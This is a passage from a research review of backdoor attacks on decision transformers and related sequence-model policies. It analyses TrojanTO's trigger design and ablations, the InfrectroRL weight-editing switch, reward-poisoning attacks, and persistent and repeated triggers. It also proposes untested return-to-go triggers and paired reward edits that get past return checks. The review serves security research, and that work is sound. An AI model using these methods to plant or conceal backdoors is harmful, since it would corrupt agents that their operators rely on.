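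The averages also include the apparently impossible "arithmetic" target on Pen. Leaving it out for all three architectures would raise TrojanTO's average CP from 0.701 to about 0.74 and IMC's from 0.551 to about 0.58.

### Where the attack fails

Few of TrojanTO's results are close to its average. Of the 54 combinations of architecture, task and target, 30 had a CP above 0.9 and 13 had one below 0.3, including the three impossible cases on Pen. All 13 used the arithmetic or fixed random target. With the all-ones target, 16 of 18 combinations exceeded 0.9.

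The attack's success against the decision transformer on Hopper depended on the target action. With the all-ones target, the attack succeeded in every trial and the policy kept 0.878 of its return. The "arithmetic" target succeeded in only 2% of trials and "fixed random" in 6.7%. Hopper has three action components, the fewest of the six tasks, so a large number of components cannot explain the low success rates. Against Decision ConvFormer, the same two targets succeeded in 92.7% and 86.7% of trials. Some difference between the architectures therefore affects the attack, but Dai and colleagues do not test which one.

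The attack was difficult in AntMaze on every architecture. With the "fixed random" target, it never succeeded against the decision transformer or Graph Decision Transformer, and it succeeded in 5.3% of trials against Decision ConvFormer. Even with the all-ones target, it succeeded against the decision transformer only 64% of the time.

On Kitchen the decision transformer had the opposite problem. The backdoor worked in 96.9% of triggered trials, but the policy kept only 0.455 of its ordinary return, so a buyer who tested it against published figures would probably notice. However, BTP can mislead in comparisons across architectures. The clean decision transformer earned a return of 1.39 on this task, while the clean Decision ConvFormer earned 0.46. The backdoored decision transformer therefore still earned roughly 0.63, more than the backdoored Decision ConvFormer, whose BTP was 0.982.

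Results for the same configuration also vary between experiments, especially on Hopper, where small differences therefore mean little. For the decision transformer on Hopper with the all-ones target, CP is 0.935 in the main comparison and 0.926 in the comparison with heavier data poisoning, but 0.670 in the test of trajectory selection, which appears to use the same setup. The corresponding figures for HalfCheetah and Walker2d agree within about 0.02.

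### What each part contributes

Dai and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the whole comparison. Removing the filter means training on unfiltered trajectories. Removing batch poisoning means putting the trigger on every state in the poisoned segment. Removing alternation means finishing all the trigger updates before the first model update. Averaging their full results over the three architectures gives these CPs:

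| Task | Complete attack | No filter | No batch poisoning | No alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.586 | 0.240 | 0.521 | 0.338 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.830 | 0.932 |
| Walker2d | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| AntMaze | 0.399 | 0.635 | 0.317 | 0.169 |
| Kitchen | 0.821 | 0.852 | 0.379 | 0.712 |
| Pen | 0.598 | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.437 |
| Average | 0.701 | 0.657 | 0.517 | 0.517 |

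Alternation was the only part whose removal lowered CP on every task while barely changing the ordinary return. Without it, the average ASR fell from 0.719 to 0.507, while BTP stayed at 0.911. On the locomotion tasks, a handful of switches raised CP from 0.59 to about 0.80, but thousands of switches brought it down to 0.51, below the result without alternation. Dai and colleagues suggest fewer switches for difficult tasks. One plausible reason is that a model cannot learn a trigger that keeps changing.

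Without batch poisoning, average ASR fell to 0.528 and BTP to 0.836, but the loss was very uneven. Graph Decision Transformer's ASR halved, from 0.631 to 0.312, and Decision ConvFormer's fell from 0.814 to 0.571. The original decision transformer's barely changed, from 0.713 to 0.701. A mismatch between triggered contexts in training and ordinary contexts at run time is therefore a weaker explanation for Baffle's failures on the decision transformer than the overall average suggests. (The summary of these ablations in the paper appears to exchange the labels of the other two architectures, and the figures here follow the full results.)

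The filter helped on Hopper, Walker2d and Pen, made no difference on HalfCheetah, and did harm on AntMaze. Without it, the AntMaze CP rose for all three architectures, nearly doubling for the decision transformer from 0.302 to 0.588. This is likely because an agent that heads straight for the goal in a maze may finish quickly, while the longest recordings may come from agents that wandered. On Kitchen, the filter seems to have caused much of the damage to the decision transformer, whose BTP was 0.850 without the filter and 0.455 with it. Length indicates quality for robots that can fall over, but an attacker would have to know the task to decide whether to use it.

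### Where the trigger sits

The trigger changes three components of the state, the same number as in Baffle. Dai and colleagues tried several sets of three with the "arithmetic" target, and the choice could decide whether the attack worked at all. Their component numbers correspond to the physical quantities below in the simulators' standard layout:

| Components that carry the trigger | HalfCheetah (ASR) | Walker2d (ASR) |
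|---|---|---|
| Body tilt and two joint angles | 0.915 | 0.880 |
| Three joint angles of one leg | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Three velocities of the body | 0.480 | 0.569 |
| Rotation speed of the body and two joint speeds | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| Body tilt, its rotation speed and one joint speed | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| All 17 components | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A larger trigger was no better, since changing all 17 components never worked. Dai and colleagues do not explain this.

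In their later experiments, they used the set that had worked best in a small sample on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. TrojanTO's results on HalfCheetah are also the strongest in the main comparison. A real attacker could search in the same way, so the results are still valid as a demonstration. But the comparison may overstate TrojanTO's performance on these two tasks and understate it on the others, where a different position might have worked better.

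Testing trigger positions one by one is slow, so Dai and colleagues looked for a way to predict which would work. They tried Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to show which parts of an image most affect a classifier's output. On the decision transformer, its heatmaps consistently showed some state components to be more influential than others. But on Walker2d, triggers on the three most influential components and triggers on the three least influential both did worse than triggers on random components. A second predictor, based on the neural tangent kernel (a mathematical description of how a network responds to gradient updates), showed no clear relation to success either.

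This result makes sense because Grad-CAM measures which components affect the clean policy's output, whereas a backdoor depends on how easily the model can learn a new response to a component without degrading its old ones. A component that is very important for balance may be hard to repurpose, while one that the model ignores may have too little influence on the output for fine-tuning to build on.

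### Which values the trigger takes

The values matter as much as the position. For a separate test, Dai and colleagues fixed the trigger on the three body velocities, kept the "arithmetic" target and compared five ways of choosing the values, each without further trigger updates:

| Source of the trigger values | HalfCheetah (ASR) | Walker2d (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 0.000 | 0.617 |
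| Baffle's values | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Values recorded alongside actions close to the target | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Learned by gradient steps | 0.557 | 0.367 |
| Far outside the normal range | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Only the learned values worked on both tasks, though a hand-made trigger beat them on Walker2d. The trigger in the third row failed completely, even though states that already go with similar actions might be expected to pair easily with the target. Extreme values also failed completely, although they are the easiest to tell apart from ordinary input, so being unusual is evidently not enough to make a trigger work.

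Learned triggers may be easier to detect than Baffle's, a drawback that none of the paper's metrics measure. On Walker2d, the learned values were many times larger than Baffle's, which are medians of the data, so a check on whether sensor readings stay within a normal range might catch a learned trigger and miss one of Baffle's. BTP does not capture this because it measures the policy's behaviour when there is no trigger.

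### Tolerance to noise

A trigger that must be exact would be hard to deliver through real sensors. Dai and colleagues scaled each trigger component by a random factor, up to 10% larger or smaller, and measured the ASR with the all-ones target:

| Largest random change | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 1% | 0.895 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 5% | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.897 |
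| 10% | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.777 |

The attack success rate fell gradually or not at all. These figures are probably a best case because the position and target were the easiest of those tested. An interior target would leave less room for error, since the output would have to stay within the tolerance on both sides. The noise also affected only the trigger, while real sensor noise would disturb the rest of the state too.

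Tolerance to noise also helps defenders. A backdoor that responds to approximate triggers will also respond to patterns the attacker never chose, which researchers call pseudo triggers. The more pseudo triggers there are, the more likely someone is to set off the backdoor by accident or find it by searching.

### What the 0.3% figure measures

The abstract of *TrojanTO* gives the attack's budget as 0.3% of trajectories, and Dai and colleagues compare this with Baffle's 10% to argue that their attack is stealthier and more efficient. The comparison is misleading because the 0.3% is ten trajectories divided by an average dataset size, and the attacker alters none of the data the victim trained on.

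This percentage depends more on the size of the victim's training set than on the attack. If the victim had trained on ten times as much data, the same attack would have a percentage one tenth as large. The trigger is common during the attack itself, since every batch has a poisoned copy. One existing attack uses no data at all, so its rate would be 0%.

Ten trajectories is still a notably small number, but it may understate what the attacker needs. If the ten are those left after the length filter, the attacker must record more than ten. Choosing a good position for the trigger also took several complete attacks, each of which the attacker has to test in a simulator.

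A test with larger budgets gives a better idea of what the data are for. Dai and colleagues varied the number of trajectories on Hopper and averaged the results over three target actions and two victims, the decision transformer and Decision ConvFormer:

| Trajectories | ASR | BTP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
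| 1,000 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

More data made the backdoor better hidden but no more reliable. For the two interior targets, the average attack success rate was about 0.5 with ten trajectories, because the attack nearly always succeeded against Decision ConvFormer and nearly always failed against the decision transformer. With a hundred times as much data, the average rose only to 0.58 for "fixed random" and fell to 0.32 for "arithmetic". The decision transformer's resistance on Hopper therefore probably depends little on how much data the attacker has.

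A fair comparison between TrojanTO and data poisoning would give the attacker the same access in both cases. For an attacker who can write to the model's weights, that access is the scarce resource, because anyone who can run the model can record more episodes. An attacker who can only contribute data cannot use TrojanTO, however much data they contribute.

### Editing the weights without data

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) introduced InfrectroRL in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, published a month after the TrojanTO preprint. The attack needs no trajectories and directly rewrites a few weights of a trained policy. They tested it in six Atari games on agents trained with PPO, a common online reinforcement learning algorithm. None of these agents was a sequence model, but as in TrojanTO, the attacker intercepts a model between training and use.

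InfrectroRL turns one neuron in each layer into a switch. In the first layer, the attacker sets to zero all of the neuron's incoming weights except those from the trigger's components $\Gamma$ (in the games, a few pixels). The neuron's output for a state $s$ is then

$$q(s) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{n \in \Gamma} w_n s_n + b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero. The attacker gives each trigger component $\Delta_n$ the highest permitted value if its weight $w_n$ is positive and the lowest if it is negative, which makes the sum as large as possible. No search is necessary. The attacker then sets the bias $b$ so that the sum on triggered input equals a small positive number $\kappa$. For any other state, the quantity inside the brackets works out as

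$$\kappa - \sum_{n \in \Gamma} |w_n (s_n - \Delta_n)|$$

so the switch stays off unless the state is very close to the trigger. Take two components that range from 0 to 1, weights of 10 and −10, and $\kappa = 1$. The trigger is (1, 0), and a state of (0.97, 0.02) gives $1 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.5$, which turns the switch on. A state of (0.4, 0.5) gives $1 - 6 - 5 = -10$, and the switch stays off.

In the later layers, the attacker picks neurons that receive input from the previous switch and raises the weights between them, so the signal grows as it passes through the network. At the output, the attacker raises the score of the target action and lowers the others.

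When the trigger is absent, the switches output zero, and the policy behaves like the original with one neuron per layer removed. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound on how much this removal can reduce return, for a simplified policy with one hidden layer. But with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted returns of any two policies differ by at most $100\,r_{\max}$. The bound is tighter than that only if the removal changes the distribution of next states by less than about half a percent, so the experiments are better evidence of concealment than the theorem.

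In those experiments, the triggered agent took the target action 99.25% to 100% of the time in all six games. Without the trigger, the edited policies kept their full return in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, 94.4% of it in Beam Rider, 87.3% in Seaquest and 85.2% in Qbert. With the trigger, the return fell by 73% to 100%. In their worst games, two earlier attacks that interfere with training, TrojDRL and BadRL, produced the target action 27% and 50% of the time, respectively.

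InfrectroRL's hit rate is higher than TrojanTO's 0.719, but an Atari agent chooses from a small set of discrete actions, so the switch only has to give one action the highest score, whereas TrojanTO must bring every component of a continuous action within a tolerance of the target. The choice of target action also mattered little in the four Atari games where Vyas and colleagues varied it, though they measured the loss of return rather than the hit rate. They suggest that repeating any one action tends to leave the agent stuck in a corner.

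Vyas and colleagues expect their method to work on any algorithm with a policy network, including those with continuous outputs. A decision transformer would present at least two difficulties, though neither paper tests them. First, its layers normalize their activations and mix information across the context window, so a signal from a single neuron may not pass through as cleanly as in a plain feed-forward network. Second, the switch would have to cancel the ordinary action as well as add the target. If the clean output is 0.3 in one state and −0.6 in another, adding a fixed amount cannot bring both to 0.2. If the output layer is bounded, adding a very large amount would send both to the upper limit. Direct editing might therefore work for the all-ones target and fail for targets inside the action range, much as data poisoning does. Dai and colleagues name model editing as a promising next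 step because it would replace the fine-tuning that TrojanTO requires with a few seconds of computation.

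## Can the return-to-go token carry the trigger?

The return-to-go token could in principle carry the trigger, because it is an input like any other, but no published attack appears to have used it. As of October 2026, searches of preprint archives found no return-to-go triggers, no backdoors that respond to the target return, and no backdoors in prompt-conditioned decision transformers, which receive a short example trajectory as a prompt. The searches did not cover work outside those archives or papers that describe the same idea as poisoning of reward-conditioned policies, so an attack may exist in either group.

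Recent definitions of a trigger also leave this input out. *UBA-ORL* (2026), which concerns backdoors that stay dormant until a developer makes the model forget some of its training data, defines a trigger for offline learners as a change to the observation:

$$g(s) = (1-m)\odot s + m\odot\tau$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for each state component that the attacker overwrites and 0 elsewhere, and $\tau$ holds the replacement values. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, sorts triggers into changes to a single state and sequences of actions. Neither the mask nor this classification covers the return-to-go token, probably because most reinforcement-learning policies take no return as input.

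A decision transformer takes a return-to-go token as input, and an attacker could influence it through the user's request, the recorded rewards or the rewards that arrive while the agent runs. These routes are inferred from how the model works, and nobody has reported testing them.

### An unusual target return

An attacker could train the model to output the target action whenever the requested return has an unusual value. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), a paper on making policies follow the return they receive, adds one offset $g$ to every return-to-go in the context window. Putting the same offset into the attack objective of Dai and colleagues, in place of the change to the state, gives

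$$\sum_{s} \lVert \tilde{\pi}([a],[s],[\hat{R}]+g)_t - a^\dagger \rVert + \lambda \lVert \tilde{\pi}([a],[s],[\hat{R}])_t - \pi([a],[s],[\hat{R}])_t \rVert$$

Shifting every return-to-go token by the same amount matches what happens when someone changes the target return at the start of an episode, because each later token is the previous one minus a reward. If the rewards are 1, 0 and 2, raising the target return from 3 to 103 changes the tokens from 3, 2 and 2 to 103, 102 and 102. One change to the target return therefore marks the whole episode, whereas a state trigger requires tampering with the observations each time.

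An attacker with write access to the weights could fine-tune on this objective directly. An attacker who can only poison data would have to supply trajectories whose recorded rewards add up to the unusual return, and for them a rare value has one great advantage. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, describe a perfectly trained return-conditioned policy as the recorded behaviour, filtered to the episodes with the requested return $z$:

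$$\pi_z(a_t \mid \text{history}, s_t) = \rho(a_t \mid \text{history}, s_t, \hat{R}_t = z)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of actions in the dataset. If no clean episode has the return $z$, every episode with that return comes from the attacker, even if the attacker supplied only ten of ten thousand trajectories. A real network only approximates this filter. It fits all returns with the same weights, and ten trajectories contribute so little to the training loss that the network may never learn them.

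### Edited rewards in the dataset

The return-to-go at each step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. If the attacker adds $c$ to the recorded reward at step $k$, the return-to-go rises by $c$ at step $k$ and every earlier step, and stays the same at later steps. At run time, the software subtracts each reward from the return-to-go as it arrives, so adding $c$ to the reward reported at step $k$ lowers every later return-to-go by $c$.

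| Change | Rewards | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Dataset: add 10 to the last reward | 1, 1, 11 | 13, 12, 11 |
| Dataset: add 10 to the first reward | 11, 1, 1 | 13, 2, 1 |
| Dataset: take 10 from the first, add 10 to the second | −9, 11, 1 | 3, 12, 1 |
| Run time, target return 3: report the first reward as −9 | −9, 1, 1 | 3, 12, 11 |

The second row shows why a precise trigger is hard for an attacker to create. When only the last step contains the target action, the edit still raises the return-to-go of the two clean steps before it by 10, so the model learns ordinary actions for returns-to-go of 13 and 12 and the target action for 11. In a thousand-step episode, an edit at the last step shifts all thousand return-to-go tokens.

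The fourth row avoids this with two opposite reward edits, which cancel at every return-to-go token except the one between them. The edits also leave the episode's total return unchanged, so a check of episode returns would miss them. Checking individual rewards would catch them, because the record would contain a large loss followed immediately by an equally large gain.

### Falsified rewards at run time

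Anyone who can falsify the rewards that update the return-to-go can alter the model's input without touching the state or the user's request. Many other policies are not vulnerable to this attack. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) point out in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* that research on reward poisoning has mostly studied policies that act on the current state alone, and that the behaviour of these policies after training does not depend on rewards.

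One false reward shifts the return-to-go for the rest of the episode, as the last row of the table shows. On a clean model, this only changes how much return the agent still has to earn. A backdoor attack would have to train the model to treat the shifted values as a trigger.

### Stealth and access

Users of a decision transformer usually ask for a high return because they want good performance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) describes a high target return as the way to maximize the return at test time. A backdoor triggered by high target returns would fire in nearly every episode, including the buyer's first test. BTP would collapse, so the backdoor would not stay hidden.

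An ordinary value in the middle of the range is no better as a trigger, because the return-to-go passes through such values as it falls during the episode. If the trigger were any return-to-go within a band 100 wide, a HalfCheetah agent earning about 5 per step would activate it for about 20 steps of every episode.

The attacker is left with values that no user requests and no ordinary run passes through, such as a return far above what the task allows. To activate the backdoor, the attacker must control the request, for example through a configuration file or a planning program that sets the target. On tasks where the model follows its target closely, someone with that access can already make a clean model perform badly by requesting a low return. The backdoor would add the ability to force a specific action.

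Developers may also find such a trigger by accident, because they often look for the best target return by trial and error. Tang, Marques and colleagues tried the same set of target returns for every method in their tests on simulated robots and kept each method's best result. However, a poor score at one extreme target would not necessarily look suspicious, because clean decision transformers sometimes do badly at such targets too.

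Falsifying rewards avoids the conflict over the request. In a task where rewards are never negative, the return-to-go can only fall or stay level during a clean episode, so a sudden rise could serve as a trigger that users and testers never produce, whatever target they choose. The attacker needs access to the reward signal instead, and the difficulty of getting it depends on where the rewards come from. An outsider has little opportunity to falsify rewards that a robot computes from its own sensors. If an online service uses customer ratings as rewards, anyone with an account could submit one, although a single rating would normally be too small to cause a conspicuous jump. The software could also block large jumps by rejecting any reward outside the task's normal range.

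### The reward-editing test

Dai and colleagues tested whether editing rewards helps a trigger in the state. They ran TrojanTO without batch poisoning and replaced the rewards in the poisoned data with one of several preset values. The trigger altered three velocities of the robot's body, and the target action was all-ones. On both Walker2d and Hopper, ASR and BTP followed similar curves throughout the attack, whichever reward they used. Dai and colleagues conclude that editing rewards does not help plant backdoors in sequence models, so their main attack leaves the returns-to-go unchanged.

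The test supports a narrower conclusion because the complete TrojanTO hits the easy all-ones target in 97.9% of triggered trials on average, which leaves almost no room for a helpful reward to raise the success rate. A helpful reward might make more difference for a target inside the action range.

Dai and colleagues also do not state whether they recomputed the returns-to-go after changing the rewards, which affects what the result means. The returns-to-go are the model's only information about rewards, so if they stayed the same, every version of the test gave the model the same input, and the curves had to agree apart from random variation. If Dai and colleagues did recompute them, the result shows that the model connected the state trigger with the target action regardless of the return that came with it. The released code should show which they did.

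Even the second reading would not rule out a return-to-go trigger. Every poisoned example contained the state trigger, so the model could learn the backdoor without using the return-to-go. Testing the return-to-go as a trigger would have to leave the states clean.

### How closely do models follow the return-to-go?

A trigger in the return-to-go can work only if the model's actions depend on that token. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return, and credits this view to Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022):

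$$\Pi_{\text{DT}} = \{\pi_z \mid z \in \mathbb{R}_+\}$$

If a model came close to this ideal, an attacker could corrupt the policy for one value of $z$ and leave the others intact. If a model ignored its return-to-go, no value of it could trigger a backdoor. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that trained models fall somewhere between these extremes, and that where they fall varies by task.

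The effect of the target return is easier to study in small games, where every action and outcome is known. Tang, Marques and colleagues trained decision transformers on games in which an opponent moves after the agent, using 100,000 episodes of random play that covered every possible sequence of moves. In the simplest game, the agent chooses between two actions. A strong opponent can hold the agent's return to 0 after the first action but only to 1 after the second, so the second is safer. In the training data, both actions sometimes led to the highest return, 6, when the random opponent played badly. The decision transformer did not reliably choose the safer action when given a target return of 6, but it reached the best guaranteed return when given a target of about 1.

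A gambling game gave a similar result. Its three actions have worst-case returns of −15, −6 and 1. As the target return rose from 1 towards 5, the model more often chose the action with the −15 worst case, because that action had sometimes led to 5 in the recordings. In both games, the target return influenced the model's actions and made it perform worse. A trigger needs only this kind of influence on the action, whether or not the agent then earns the target return.

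The remedy in the same paper comes close to an experiment on edited returns-to-go. Tang, Marques and colleagues first estimate, for each recorded step, the return the agent could still secure against the strongest opponent moves in the data. They then replace the recorded returns-to-go with these estimates and train an ordinary decision transformer on the same states and actions. In the board game Connect Four, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the new labels changed the average results considerably:

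| Opponent's chance of playing its best move deliberately | Original returns-to-go | Replaced returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

The effect on simulated robots was less consistent. With an opponent disturbing the robot's movements, and with the least random of three datasets, the worst-case return rose from 112 to 478 on Hopper but fell slightly on Walker2d, from 430 to 406. The Hopper figure varied widely between runs.

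These results suggest that rewards can matter even to a learner that never maximizes them. Changing the labels alone can change what a decision transformer does, and an attacker could replace them with harmful values as easily as a developer can with protective ones. However, the protective method replaces the labels on the whole dataset, and an attacker who contributes one trajectory in ten would have much less influence.

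A very rare high return can also have a large effect. Tang, Cheng and Kumar show this with a two-stage game that involves chance. Two of the three opening actions always return 8. If the agent takes the third and the opponent replies well, there is a 90% chance of a position worth at most 5 and a 10% chance of one worth up to 15. The third action is therefore worth $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 15 = 6$, less than the other two, but the protective method of 2024 overrates it because its estimates ignore how unlikely the 15 is. An ordinary decision transformer with a target of 15 should also prefer the third action, since no other action led to 15 in the recordings. If a few lucky episodes can mislead a model this way, a few forged ones might too, but none of these experiments included an attacker who tampered with the data.

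### Falsified rewards in a related transformer

The closest direct evidence on false rewards at run time comes from a different model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which takes raw rewards as input and has no return-to-go. It is trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of past states, actions and rewards. On a new task, its weights stay fixed and it infers which actions yield high rewards from the rewards received so far.

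Sasnauskas and colleagues (ICML 2026) attacked this model by falsifying its rewards. Their main test is a bandit problem in which the agent makes 500 choices per episode among five options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs between 0 and 1. After each choice, there is a 40% chance that the agent receives a false reward, which is the true reward plus an amount the attacker has set for that arm. Over several rounds, the attacker adjusts these amounts to minimize the agent's true payoff, with a penalty if they become too large overall.

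Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.8 and the next best has 0.6. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the best arm's reward 40% of the time, its average appears to be $0.8 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. The agent then prefers the second arm and loses an average of 0.2 in reward per choice.

Sasnauskas and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best arm. An agent that chose at random would have a regret of about 167 in this problem. The table also includes Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, and a version of the transformer that the researchers trained further while attackers falsified its rewards:

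| Algorithm | No attack | Random false rewards | Attack optimized against the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Same model after training under attack | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |

The attack multiplied the transformer's regret by about five but did less damage to it than to the two standard algorithms. In a second bandit problem, where arms share features, the transformer fared worse than the standard method, a version of UCB called LinUCB. The transformer's regret rose from 3.35 to 71.42, while LinUCB's rose from 3.51 to 35.22.

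Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested a small grid world with two goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. The attacker could change each observed reward by at most 1. The transformer's average episode reward fell from 306.8 to 143.5. An attack optimized against Q-learning, a value-based method that learned each grid from scratch over 100 episodes, lowered its average only from 225.6 to 224.7.

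Training under attack helped mainly against the kind of attacker used in training. The regret of a model trained only against fixed attacks rose from 22.8 to 88.1 when the attacker could adapt to the agent's earlier choices. Training against adaptive attackers limited regret under adaptive attack to 37.1, but raised regret without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

This is not a backdoor, because the attacker changes no weights and plants no trigger. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is meant to adapt its behaviour to rewards, so a false reward misleads it about which action is best. In a decision transformer, the same false reward would change only the return-to-go, so the size of these losses does not carry over. The experiments do show that an attacker can steer a transformer policy towards worse actions through rewards alone, without altering the states it observes. To plant a specific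 response to such rewards, an attacker would still need one of the untested methods above.

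## Can a trigger, or its effect, extend over several timesteps?

A backdoor in a decision transformer can continue to affect its actions well after the step that activates it. Dai and colleagues planted backdoors in which one triggered state led to the target action for up to 15 further steps. There is weaker evidence that the trigger can also be spread over several timesteps. One research team has tested such triggers on a variant of the decision transformer, but a single state may have been enough to activate the backdoor.

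A pattern trigger is a sequence of events, and the backdoor fires only when the sequence is complete. In a persistent backdoor, a brief trigger causes behaviour that continues after the trigger has gone. With a repeated trigger, the attacker shows an ordinary one-step trigger many times, and the policy needs no memory. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), which proposes a defence, treats a one-step trigger as a pattern of length one.

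### What fits in a window of 20 steps

A decision transformer receives recent timesteps as well as the current state, so a trigger can be a pattern that extends over several timesteps. A policy that receives only the current state can respond to such a pattern only if that state contains a trace of it.

Dai and colleagues gave their models a context window of $K=20$, so the input at step $t$ contains the states from step $t-19$ to step $t$. A trigger in the state at step 100 is therefore part of the input for 20 actions, those at steps 100 to 119, and cannot directly affect later ones.

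A pattern trigger uses up part of this span. Suppose the pattern takes $m$ steps, and the attacker wants the effect to last $k$ steps after the pattern is complete. The whole pattern stays in view for that long only if

$$m + k \le K$$

With $K=20$, a one-step trigger can affect actions for 19 further steps, and a five-step pattern can do so for 15 steps after it is complete. A 20-step pattern can affect only the action at the step that completes it.

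Some traces of the trigger can remain after it leaves the window. By step $t+20$, the window may contain 19 copies of the target action, and an attacker could train the model to keep choosing that action whenever it receives such a run. The return-to-go can also retain a trace. If a robot that normally earns 3 per step earns nothing for 20 steps, every later return-to-go is 60 higher than it would have been. An attacker could in principle use either trace to make a backdoor last indefinitely, but Dai and colleagues do not test this.

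For Decision ConvFormer the limit may be much lower than 20 steps, because each layer mixes only neighbouring timesteps. With three layers, a trigger could directly affect only the next few actions.

### One trigger, many target actions

To build a persistent backdoor, Dai and colleagues trained the model to output the target action at the triggered step and at the $k$ steps after it, when the states were clean again. They tested durations of up to 15 steps with the all-ones target. The table gives CP:

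| Further steps $k$ | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

Dai and colleagues describe a minor loss of CP as the duration grows. That fits HalfCheetah, but CP was lowest at ten steps on Hopper and at five on Walker2d, so there is no general trend. The largest drop, on Walker2d, was only 0.117.

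These are probably best-case results, because all-ones was the easiest target in their other experiments. Dai and colleagues do not say whether all the actions must match the target for a trial to count as a success, or only the last one. They also do not name the victim model, although the zero-duration figures for HalfCheetah and Walker2d equal those of the decision transformer in their comparison with heavier data poisoning.

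Dai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor must switch off once the trigger leaves the context window. This follows from the architecture for any direct effect of the trigger, but their longest test ended at 15 steps, before the trigger had left the window. By then, the model may have been copying its own recent actions instead of responding to the trigger. Replacing the past actions in the window with ordinary ones during the test would show which it was doing.

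### The same trigger, shown repeatedly

An attacker who can tamper with many observations does not need a persistent backdoor. Dai and colleagues followed the procedure of Gong and colleagues and varied either the interval between triggers or the number of consecutive triggered steps. They compared TrojanTO with the adapted Baffle. The figures are shares of the clean policy's return, averaged over five random seeds:

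| Trigger schedule | Baffle | TrojanTO |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.751 | 0.866 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.619 | 0.398 |
| Every 20 steps | 0.558 | 0.273 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.479 | 0.162 |
| 5 consecutive steps | 0.514 | 0.766 |
| 10 consecutive steps | 0.558 | 0.018 |
| 20 consecutive steps | 0.484 | 0.018 |

Triggers sustained for ten or twenty steps drive the return of TrojanTO's victim to nearly zero, but five consecutive triggers reduce it by only about 12%, less than they reduce the return of Baffle's victim. Dai and colleagues' claim that sustained triggers drive the return to nearly zero therefore doesn't hold for five steps.

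A likely explanation is that the simulated robot can recover its balance after five forced actions but not after ten. A fall ends the episode, so further triggers have no effect, which would also explain why ten and twenty steps gave the same figure. This is a guess, because Dai and colleagues do not name the tasks behind these averages.

Triggers spread over the episode also did a lot of damage. In TrojanTO, one trigger every 50 steps, or at most 20 in a thousand-step episode, cut the victim's return by more than half. Each forced action may disturb the robot's gait for a while, and the disturbances add up.

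If ten forced actions in a row are enough to ruin an episode, a persistent backdoor could do the same damage with one tampered observation instead of ten, which would make the attack harder to notice at run time. Dai and colleagues measured CP for the persistent backdoor but not the return after it fired, so the two experiments do not show whether it does the same damage.

### Earlier backdoors in recurrent policies

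Backdoors with lasting effects are older than the decision transformer. Researchers first planted them in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and pass a memory vector from each step to the next. The studies below used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory $c_t$ changes by the rule

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ enters. Each component of both gates lies between 0 and 1.

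Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, trained an LSTM agent to cross a grid with holes in it while observing only the neighbouring squares. The user's destination was in the top right corner and the attacker's in the top left. The attacker, who controlled the whole training process, showed a coloured patch for one step at a random time in some training episodes, and from then on rewarded the agent only for reaching the attacker's destination.

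The agent learned both routes. On 15 × 15 grids with 15 holes, it reached the user's destination in 95.9% of trials without the trigger, compared with 98.6% for a clean agent. When the trigger appeared for a single step, it reached the attacker's destination in 97.6% of trials. That rate fell to 54.9% on a 7 × 7 grid with seven holes, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the memory had not settled when the trigger appeared.

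Yang and colleagues also looked for where the network stored the switch. In both the clean and the backdoored agent, some memory cells did not respond to the trigger and others responded briefly before returning to normal. Only the backdoored agent had cells that left their normal range and stayed outside it. When the researchers changed the values of these cells by hand, the agent still avoided the holes but changed its destination.

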